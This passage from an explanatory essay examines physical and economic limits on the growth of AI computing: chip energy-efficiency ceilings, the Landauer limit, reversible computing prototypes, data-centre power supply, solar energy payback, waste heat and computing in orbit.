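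To compare this ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues convert it to 16-bit operations. The simplest way to multiply two numbers takes steps proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². A factor of five either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times, which Ho and colleagues report as 50 to 1,000 in a summary of the paper.

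A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, the rate they use for the period since 2000, the gain would take 21 years from 2023, until about 2044. The range of 40 to 1,000 gives an end date between 2038 and 2050. If efficiency keeps rising by 40 per cent a year, as Epoch AI found for leading AI chips, it would reach the central estimate in about 16 years. These dates assume steady progress up to the ceiling, but progress would probably slow before reaching it.

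Two of the assumptions could shift the result considerably, in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues count mainly the energy used by the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, and not the energy used to reach memory, which is large in present chips. A real program would reach its limit earlier unless engineers also made memory access far more efficient. The 16-bit ceiling is also based on energy use rising with the square of a number's length, but the energy needed to move a number rises only in proportion to its length. If all energy use scaled that way, the 16-bit ceiling would be four times as high and the possible gain over the H100 about 840-fold.

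Chips released since the H100 have already made some of this improvement. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule on Sharma's figures, about a factor of 120 below the 4-bit ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts current chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule but doesn't state the precision. If it means 8-bit operations, the remaining factor is again about 120. By early 2025, then, newer chips had improved on the H100 by a little less than a factor of two. If leading chips have improved by 40 per cent a year since the H100 went on sale in 2022, the improvement is now closer to a factor of four, and a factor of about 50 remains.

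Better manufacturing alone would deliver the remaining efficiency gains slowly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. A 1.7-fold gain in five years amounts to a doubling every six and a half years. AI chips have improved faster because their designers have also specialised the circuits and used numbers with fewer bits, but numbers already down to 4 bits can't be shortened much further.

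An older estimate is a reason not to treat the ceiling as final. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10¹⁰ operations per joule at 64 bits. El Capitan sustains six times that. Frank's figure applied only to 2005 technology and was not a general limit. Ho and colleagues' estimate is similarly limited, since it excludes optical and analogue computing, processors that calculate inside their memory, new materials such as carbon nanotubes, and circuits that recover their energy.

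### Why erasing a bit costs energy

The Landauer limit applies to all of these technologies whenever they erase information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must give off heat when it merges two logical states into one.

1. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible physical states. Its entropy, which measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
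2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible states have become one, and the entropy of the bit has fallen to zero.
3. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Q must therefore be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can pay for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible next to their other uncertainties.)

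Ordinary logic gates routinely merge states. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output only 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits. Resetting a bit whose value is known need not use any energy, because its entropy is already zero.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two wells. They forced it into one well and measured the heat released, which approached kT ln 2 as they moved the bead more slowly. Another group confirmed the result more precisely in 2014. In 2016 researchers flipped a tiny magnetic memory bit using 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44 per cent above the minimum, and a 2018 experiment extended the tests to molecular magnets at one degree above absolute zero. Some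 philosophers of physics, notably John Norton, have called the usual arguments for the limit circular, though these measurements and later derivations from the second law support it.

Cooling a computer doesn't avoid the limit either. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes only a 75th of the energy it takes at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to move the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would need 75 times the energy given off in the cold. The two factors cancel exactly, and real refrigerators need more. Gurses makes the general point that the limit depends on the temperature at which a machine finally releases its heat.

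### How far a floating-point operation is from the limit

An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. That ratio greatly overstates the chip's inefficiency, because an operation must erase more than one bit. It takes in two numbers and outputs one, so even a perfect circuit that keeps only the output must erase about as many bits as one number contains. Forethought counts 8 bits for an 8-bit operation and rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times its figure for current chips. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, closing that gap would take 58 years.

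Practical circuits erase much more, because every gate overwrites its previous output. The lean multiplier in the CMOS model switches 30 transistors for a 4-bit operation and about 480 for a 16-bit one.

Speed and reliability further increase the energy required. The thermal motion of atoms can push a switch backwards, and a switch that dissipates only kT ln 2 fails often. According to Gurses, a failure rate of p requires dissipating about kT ln(1/p). For one failure in 10¹⁵ this is 35 kT, about 50 times the Landauer limit. Gurses uses 71 kT as a reference for extreme reliability. Neither figure is a strict bound, because a switch driven slowly enough can be arbitrarily reliable while dissipating roughly kT ln 2.

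The table shows how the H100's distance from the limit depends on what a 16-bit operation has to pay for.

| What the operation pays for | Least energy (joules) | H100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 250 million times as much |
| 16 erased bits | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 15 million times |
| 480 switches at the Landauer limit | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 times |
| 480 switches at 71 kT each | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5,000 times |
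| The CMOS ceiling, with wires and overheads | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 207 times |

The comparison also depends on what counts as a switch. The essay that predicted an AI winter from energy costs put chips at 1,175 times the Landauer limit per transistor switch in 2020. Gurses finds published values from 0.032 femtojoules for one very small transistor to about 3 femtojoules for a practical circuit with its wiring, or 11,000 to a million times the limit. The essay's estimate that chips would reach the limit in about 20 years therefore seems to understate how much room is left for improvement, and to greatly understate how hard it would be for engineers to use all of it.

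### What happens at a ceiling

Once efficiency reaches its maximum, η_max, computation is proportional to the power used (C = η_max × P), so its elasticity with respect to power is 1. At the CMOS ceiling, a gigawatt of chips could perform 2.9 × 10²³ sixteen-bit operations per second. A higher ceiling would allow more computation per gigawatt, but computation would still be proportional to power.

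The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, while their power use has grown 2.0-fold. Ten years at those rates would multiply power use by about 1,000. Without gains in efficiency, the same growth in performance would multiply power use by about 9,500.

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² operations at the CMOS ceiling. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

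### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a machine that never erased anything could in principle use less energy than the limit. According to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, gains from conventional methods will soon slow and further progress will require reversible computing. A reversible computer needs logic that loses no information and circuits that recover their charge.

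A gate is logically reversible if its inputs can be worked out from its outputs. A NOT gate is reversible and an AND gate is not, but a larger reversible gate can compute AND. The Toffoli gate has three wires, passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third wire starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which still hold the inputs. Applying the gate again returns the third wire to 0.

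A long calculation with reversible gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the gates save. According to Works in Progress, Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. In his method, which Kurzweil relies on, the machine copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results.

The machine erases nothing, but it performs twice as many steps and needs memory for all the intermediate results, plus blank memory for the answer. Errors are random bits that the machine cannot uncompute, and erasing each one takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

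Logical reversibility saves no energy by itself, because an ordinary circuit would still burn CV² every time it charged and discharged a wire. The remedy, called adiabatic charging, replaces the fixed supply voltage with one that ramps up gradually. The voltage of the wire follows the supply closely, so little voltage is left across the transistor to produce heat. When the supply ramps down again, the charge flows back into it. If the ramp lasts for a time T (here a duration, not a temperature) and the path has resistance R, each ramp dissipates

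E = (RC / T) × CV²

as long as T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural charging time. A ramp ten times as long as RC loses 0.1 CV², a fifth of the usual ½CV², and one a hundred times as long loses a fiftieth. Real circuits also have a fixed loss that slow ramps cannot remove, and they leak the whole time. Thornton therefore writes the energy per cycle as

E(T) ≈ (RC / T) × CV² + fixed loss + leakage power × T

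As the circuit slows down, the first term falls and the last one rises. Once they are equal, slowing the circuit further increases the energy used per operation.

Adiabatic switching and logical reversibility depend on each other. If an adiabatic gate erases a bit, the charge cannot return to the supply, and the circuit loses a full CV² of energy. Thornton puts CMOS switching energy at about a million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. Logical reversibility is therefore useful long before chips come near that limit, because it lets them recover the much larger amounts of energy they waste now.

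### The price of recovering energy

More chips can make up for slower operation. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. Strictly, that factor applies to power, because each operation uses half the energy and the chip performs half as many operations per second. Two such chips together perform as many operations per second as the original while using half the power.

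This trade gets expensive on a large scale. For M chips running at speed f, computation is proportional to M × f and power to M × f². Ten times the computation on the same power therefore takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed. If a company buys only ten times as many chips and runs them at the same speed, its power use rises tenfold, and energy is again proportional to computation. Reversible computing would let computation grow faster than energy use, but only for buyers who can afford a lot of extra hardware.

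At present prices, reversible chips would lose money. Suppose one cost the same as an H100 and used the same energy at full speed. Running two at half speed instead of one at full speed would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but add $30,000 in hardware costs. This would pay only if the electricity for one chip at full speed cost more than twice as much as the chip, and it now costs a tenth as much. The comparison slightly overstates the loss, because an H100 sells for well above its manufacturing cost and cooler chips can sit closer together. But reversible chips would probably also cost more to make. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and they need several power supplies with carefully timed voltage ramps. If the circuit that generates those ramps is inefficient, it loses the energy that the logic saves.

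The shortage of design tools is another obstacle. Engineers mostly draw adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton found few programs that produce them automatically and none that minimises energy directly, so he wrote one. He still doubts that the method will suit general-purpose processors, and expects it to work best for repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, which would include much of the arithmetic in AI.

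### What prototypes have measured

The most advanced test so far is Vaire's Ice River chip. In May 2025 the company said its first tests suggested that it could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the claim. Michael Frank, who made the 2005 estimate, now works at Vaire. He was interested in AI as a student in the 1990s and turned to efficient computing when he realised how much energy AI would need (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

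In tests that August, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit uses divided by the energy the new one uses, the adder saves 29 per cent, which matches the Science News figure, and the capacitor array, which does no computation, saves 44 per cent.

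This is a real achievement, because the measurement covers the power supply as well as the logic. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recovering supply on one piece of silicon. But the practical saving is small. A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, which ordinary chips have gained about every 16 months since 2000. Vaire also made the chip with 22-nanometre technology, several generations behind current AI processors. Its logic consisted of shift registers and adders that Earley described to eeNews Europe as simple and unoptimised, because the team had put most of its effort into the power supply.

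Simulations suggest that newer manufacturing could do better. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, simulated adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometre process. Single gates used up to 3.8 times less energy than ordinary ones, and an adder up to 5.3 times less. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found a similar saving of up to about fivefold, but only at reduced frequencies and raised voltages. A fivefold saving would equal about six years of ordinary progress. The gains can be larger still in theory. A model in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) recycles 29/30 of the energy from one clock cycle to the next.

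None of these results comes from a complete reversible processor running an AI model. A useful test would compare such a processor with a current AI chip at the same total speed and include the energy used by memory, which adiabatic arithmetic does not reduce. Vaire aims for hardware that "decouples energy consumption from growth in computing power" and believes that all computing will be reversible in 15 years. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it but has "a challenge ahead". Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

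### Which limits are laws of physics

Only the first limit in the table follows directly from a law of physics that applies to every machine. The others depend on conditions that engineers can change.

| Limit | Source | How a machine could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 of heat per erased random bit | Second law of thermodynamics | By erasing fewer bits |
| Extra heat for fast, reliable switching | Thermal noise and finite time | By working more slowly |
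| About 36 millivolts to switch a transistor | Thermal spread of electrons over a barrier | By using another kind of switch |
| 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule | Wires, voltages and discarded charge in CMOS | By using other hardware or recovering the charge |
| High cost of reading memory | Distance between memory and arithmetic | By calculating closer to the data |

Even the first row has a theoretical exception. The second law of thermodynamics requires a machine to get rid of entropy, and Gurses cites work showing that a store of aligned spins could absorb it using angular momentum instead of energy, though nobody has proposed running a data centre this way. Reversible logic has no known minimum energy per operation, but a machine that has to finish in a reasonable time always loses some energy.

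The ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency is a forecast for ordinary CMOS alone, with a wide margin of error. It is still the most relevant limit for the next two decades, because no alternative has yet produced a competitive processor. For efficiency to keep doubling after the 2040s, the industry will probably have to replace ordinary CMOS, and how fast CMOS improved in the past gives little indication of how long that would take.

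## How fast the energy supply can grow

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects world electricity use to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That yearly increase is more than twice what all data centres used in 2025. For the next decade, the world will have enough electricity for much more computing, and the difficulty is getting it to particular sites as fast as companies want to build there. Growth faces other limits over longer periods. Power plants take energy to build, the energy they deliver ends up as heat, and a civilisation that has used all the sunlight in its solar system has to travel to find more.

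### Data centres and the grid to 2035

The power going to US data centres has risen by an average of 19 per cent a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2 per cent a year. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, takes both figures from the insurance broker Howden, which also estimates that data centres took about 5 per cent of grid capacity in 2025. At those growth rates, their share would have been 1.7 per cent in 2018 and 0.5 per cent in 2010. The 2018 figure is close to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 1.9 per cent of US electricity, but the 2010 figure is only a quarter of Koomey's estimate. Shares of capacity and of electricity are not strictly comparable, but 19 per cent probably describes the recent boom better than it does the whole period.

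Forecasts for the next ten years vary widely. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035 and to use 20 per cent of the country's electricity, up from 5.9 per cent today, Hindustan Times reports. That is 83 per cent more gigawatts than it forecast the previous December, which puts the earlier figure at about 106. Howden calculates that if data centres keep growing at the current rate but take no more than their present share of the grid, they will have to find up to 58 per cent of their power elsewhere by 2030, or about 110 gigawatts. That implies they would need about 190 gigawatts in total, five years before BloombergNEF expects demand to reach that level, and Howden itself thinks this is unlikely.

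The IEA is more cautious, forecasting in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 108 gigawatts), up from 485 in 2025. Some of the gap between this average and BloombergNEF's 194 gigawatts comes from comparing average use with capacity. BloombergNEF's figure must be capacity, because running non-stop it would consume 1,700 terawatt-hours a year, and Knight, in *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*, gives only 1,935 for all the data centres in the world.

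The US grid has never connected more than 7.1 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in one year. Goldman Sachs puts US data-centre demand at 31 gigawatts in 2025, so reaching 194 gigawatts by 2035 would mean adding about 16 a year. BloombergNEF calculates that if the grid matches its record every year, the country will still be about 19 gigawatts short in 2035, even with extra gas plants at the data centres. On these figures, the grid would supply 71 of the 163 additional gigawatts needed and 19 would be missing, so the gas plants and other off-grid sources would have to supply more than 70. Goldman Sachs and BloombergNEF may measure demand differently, however.

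If power grew by a fixed 7.1 gigawatts a year, it would rise linearly rather than exponentially, and computing could keep growing exponentially only through gains in efficiency.

Connections are slow because a utility has to study how each new plant or customer will affect thousands of other parts of the grid. US power projects that started up in 2025 had taken a median of five years to get from a connection request to commercial operation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. Data-centre developers typically want power within two years. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says utilities also "got out of practice" during 25 years of little growth in demand. The grid watchdog NERC now expects North America's summer peak to rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69 per cent more growth than it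 forecast a year earlier. Gramlich attributes about half of the growth in demand to data centres and the rest to electric cars, heating and new factories.

Utilities don't generally connect customers they cannot serve reliably, so Gramlich expects the shortage to delay new connections rather than cause widespread blackouts. Some data centres will accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

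Other developers are building their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, which is far less than the 110 gigawatts in Howden's calculation. Satellite images suggest that only about a fifth of the planned US projects have begun clearing land or building. An on-site plant also needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses, because the power must not be interrupted and demand varies a lot, in some cases by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection face a wait for turbines instead. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists transformers and new transmission lines as bottlenecks.

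Local opposition adds to the delays. In November 2026, US voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. New York had already become the first state to freeze the construction of large data centres, and local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 projects worth a total of $64 billion, according to a count reported by Latitude Media. Cost is part of the reason for the opposition. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University found that in four US grids, data centres paid 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs their growth caused in 2025, leaving other customers to pay about $5 billion.

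A freeze on new data centres in one place may only shift construction elsewhere. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, divide each region's likely data-centre electricity demand in 2030 by its generating capacity. The ratio is close to 0.5 in Ireland and above 0.25 in Oregon, but below 0.1 in Texas, Japan and Australia, so companies that can choose their sites still have places to build, at least for a while.

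### Price, delay and the supply of chips

People who doubt that power will hold AI back point out that electricity is a small share of the cost of AI computing. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Epoch AI puts the total yearly cost of a site that size at $8.5 billion. Electricity is then about 15 per cent of the total, or 10 per cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. *Terrestrial Compute Total Cost of Ownership*, an online cost model, puts its share at 8 per cent in 2030. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore make AI computing 8 to 15 per cent more expensive, which few buyers would notice next to the price of chips.

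A year's delay in opening a data centre costs more than a year's electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs over $500 million for a 100-megawatt US data centre, more than 5 per cent of its lifetime value. Such a site uses about $130 million of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its owner would lose less by paying double for power for three years than by opening one year late. That explains why companies accept oversized gas plants, and why xAI installed gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

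Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects US supply will "probably" keep up, even if AI data centres there need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 120 that all US industry averaged in 2025. US generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and real electricity prices have hardly moved since the early 2000s, so flat output isn't evidence that the country can't build more. Texas has built quickly. Peak solar output on its main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, according to Works in Progress, doubling about every 20 months. But the extra power all arrives at the same time of day. Over roughly the same period, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 93 per cent of its value in the day's most expensive hour to 39 per cent. A data centre that runs all night needs batteries, gas or the grid as well as solar.

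The grid also has spare capacity that it uses only at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, all of it at those times, the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts. For a site that normally runs at full power, that means shutting down for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Training a leading AI model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest US power plant's capacity of about 7, but the work could be split between sites. One study listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

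Researchers at Epoch AI have become less worried about power over time. Epoch AI at first expected power to be the first constraint, followed by the capacity to make chips. In April 2025 its researchers still thought companies would get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That December, four of its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people think, and in November 2026 Epoch AI wrote in *Our latest work* that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. By contrast, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the most acute constraint on US computing.

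Until the end of 2027, memory and chips look at least as scarce as electricity. After that, electricity seems the more likely constraint if chip makers keep up their present pace. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because chip efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the electricity those chips need grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.4), much faster than any national grid grows.

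The IEA's outlook projects that the electricity used by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing by about 25 per cent a year. If the hardware in use also becomes 40 per cent more efficient each year, AI computing would grow 1.74-fold a year and double every 15 months, instead of every nine months as it has recently. After five years it would be 16 times its starting level, compared with nearly 100 times at the recent rate, though this is still faster than Moore's law. The IEA thinks demand could turn out higher after 2030 as suppliers work through the bottlenecks.

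### How quickly an energy supply can reproduce itself

Even if permits, queues and money were no obstacle, an energy supply would have a maximum growth rate, because building more of it takes energy.

Let E be the energy, in joules, that it takes to build enough solar panels for an average output of one watt. The energy payback time T is how long the panels take to produce that much energy, which is E seconds. If a supply with output P puts everything it produces into making new panels, then

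dP/dt = P / T

and the output grows exponentially at a rate of 1/T. It cannot grow faster without energy from somewhere else.

Silicon panels at a large solar farm take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The maximum growth rate is therefore 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, the energy supply would grow 2.7-fold each year and double every eight months.

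At that rate nothing would be left to run computers, or anything else. If only a share s of the output goes into new panels, and panels last L years, the growth rate is about

s / T − 1 / L

If generating equipment lasts 25 years and a fifth of its output is reinvested, the energy supply grows by 16 per cent a year (0.20 less 0.04) and doubles every 4.3 years. Doubling every two years, as Kurzweil forecast for solar power, would take 39 per cent of all solar output. Solar power has grown fast while reinvesting a much smaller share because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants have supplied much of the energy for making panels. They can continue to do so only while solar power is small compared with the rest of the energy system.

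Manufacturing takes time as well. Energy that goes into smelting silicon today produces nothing until the finished panel is connected. If the average delay is D years, the panels coming online now are the ones that an earlier, smaller supply could afford, and the growth rate g satisfies

g = (1/T) × e^(−gD)

The table gives the doubling time of a supply that reinvests everything, for today's payback time and for one half as long.

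| Delay between using the energy and getting power | Doubling time, one-year payback | Doubling time, six-month payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 14 months |
| 5 years | 31 months | 24 months |

If new solar panels could start supplying power immediately, halving the energy needed to make them would halve the time the energy supply takes to double. But if they start after five years, the median wait to connect a US power project, the same improvement shortens the doubling time only from 31 months to 24, so building faster matters more than improving the panels.

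The energy needed to build factories slows growth further. A glass furnace that runs for thirty years makes so many panels that its construction adds little energy to each one, but in an industry that doubles every year, most furnaces are nearly new and have made few panels. Suppose building a factory takes as much energy as running it for its first six months. With a one-year payback, no delay and full reinvestment, the growth rate g then satisfies g × (1 + 0.5g) = 1, which gives 73 per cent a year instead of 100. Batteries and power lines also take energy to make, which lengthens the payback time of the whole system.

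Even the slowest case in the table grows much faster than the present energy supply. World electricity use has doubled about every 19 years and total energy use about every 45, and energy payback is not what limits either. But the power demand of the leading AI supercomputers has been doubling every year, faster than a solar supply with a two-year delay could grow even if it reinvested all its energy. AI could grow this fast because it started with such a small share of the world's energy.

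### Waste heat and the planetary ceiling

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. According to *From Earthbound to Stars* (Jiang and Das, 2025), about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects about 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. People use energy at a rate of 2 × 10¹³ watts, one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

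A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin. If people release W watts of heat and the planet absorbs S watts of sunlight, the radiating temperature settles at

255 K × (1 + W/S)^¼

The table shows the same calculation for larger amounts of energy, and how many years it would take to reach each amount if use doubled every 44.8 years, as total energy use has.

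| Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.2% | 0.1 °C | 150 |
| 100 times | 1.7% | 1.1 °C | 300 |
| 1,000 times | 17% | 10 °C | 450 |
| 6,000 times | 100% | 48 °C | 560 |

These temperatures are too low for the Earth's surface, because they leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. At 100 times today's use, waste heat comes to 3.9 watts per square metre, about the same as the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The usual estimate of the temperature rise from that doubling is around 3 °C, nearly three times the figure in the table.

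Waste heat currently causes very little warming compared with greenhouse gases. It would become a serious problem at between 100 and 1,000 times today's energy use, long before people were using all the available sunlight. If computing grows as Kurzweil expects and efficiency improves a trillionfold, energy use would reach this range in 2045. His figures imply 10¹⁶ watts, which would warm the planet by about 5 °C before counting climate feedbacks.

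Solar power on the ground adds little new heat, because the ground would have turned most of that sunlight into heat anyway. It does add some, since dark panels absorb light that pale desert sand would have reflected. Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels all add new heat, and so would solar power beamed down from space. A civilisation that wants to use hundreds of times today's energy on Earth is therefore largely limited to the sunlight that already reaches the planet, which it has to share with farms and forests.

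Sandberg extrapolates further in *Energy requirements of the singularity* and finds that in about 300 years people would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and in 911 years the whole output of the Sun. Both dates match the growth of electricity production rather than total energy use. Electricity production was about 2.5 × 10¹² watts when he wrote, and reaching the 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that the Earth receives takes 16 doublings, or 310 years at 19.3 years each. But electricity has grown faster than total energy use partly by replacing other fuels. On these trends it would overtake total energy use in about a century, which is impossible, so either electricity would have to grow more slowly or total energy use would have to grow faster. At the doubling time for total energy use, the 300 years becomes nearly 600. Sandberg calls the exercise extrapolating "wildly" and expects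 the trends to break long before then.

Jiang and Das predict that humanity will be using energy on the scale of a whole planet by about 2271, but their results are inconsistent. With nuclear power growing at 1.57 per cent a year, their simulation reaches 10¹⁶ watts in 2636 but twenty times that level in 2271. This weakens the apparent support their prediction gives to the shorter figure.

### Computing in orbit

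A data centre in space needs no grid connection and adds almost no heat to the Earth. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, its panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, so it needs only a small battery. The panels receive about 1,360 watts per square metre, while a good site on the ground averages about 250 because of night, clouds and low sun. Each panel therefore collects around five times as much energy as it would on the ground.

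Heat is harder to remove in orbit than on the ground, where data centres pass it to air or water. A satellite must radiate all of its heat. A flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides and ignoring any sunlight that falls on it. One gigawatt of computers would therefore need 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, along with pipes to carry the heat there. That is large but not unreasonable, since the solar panels for the same computers would cover more than three square kilometres. A radiator at 127 °C could be half the size, but most chips cannot run that hot.

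Whether computing in orbit pays depends on launch prices. Suppose a satellite weighs ten kilograms per kilowatt of computing, including its panels and radiators. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the cheapest list price for a large rocket today, launching one kilowatt costs $15,000. A kilowatt on the ground uses about $4,400 of electricity in five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The launch price would have to fall to about $440 per kilogram to match the electricity saved, and that excludes the cost of the panels and radiators.

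If energy is 8 per cent of the cost of a data centre on the ground, free energy in orbit can cut the total by at most 8 per cent. *Terrestrial Compute Total Cost of Ownership* treats this point as decisive. Speed is a better argument for orbit. A company that loses $500 million by waiting a year for 100 megawatts might pay a good deal to put that much hardware in orbit, if it could do so sooner than a utility could connect it on the ground.

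Several companies want to try running data centres in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, which aims to have two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips in orbit by early 2027. The same month, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. At 100 kilowatts each (an assumption made here for scale), a million satellites would provide 100 gigawatts, about as much as the IEA expects all data centres on Earth to use on average in 2030. That is roughly 100 million times the power a single H100 uses.

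### Why expansion into space cannot stay exponential

The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Orbital computing therefore greatly raises the limit on available power, but a factor of two billion is only 31 doublings. After that, more power has to come from other stars, and nothing can reach them faster than light.

Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, and uses the full output of every star as soon as it arrives. After t years it occupies a sphere with a volume of

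4πc³t³ / 3

If stars are spread evenly, the power available to a civilization expanding at a constant speed grows with the cube of time. Its proportional growth rate is 3/t, which falls as time passes. Each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time that has already passed, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. The next doubling takes 26 years when the expansion is 100 years old, and 2,600 years when it is 10,000 years old.

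An exponential curve has a constant growth rate, so it must eventually overtake any such expansion. Energy use that doubles every 44.8 years grows by about 1.5 per cent a year, and the expansion's growth rate, 3/t, falls below that after 194 years. Power that doubles every year, as it has for the leading AI supercomputers, would be growing faster than the expansion after just over four years, about when the first ships reached the nearest star.

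The galaxy's shape slows the growth in power further, because most of its stars lie in a disc roughly a thousand light years thick. Once the sphere is wider than that, it gains new stars mainly around its edge, so power grows only with the square of time. Sandberg's fourth-power limit on stored information rises faster than power does in either case, because the most information a region can hold depends on its radius as well as its mass.

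## Whether machine capability must grow with computation

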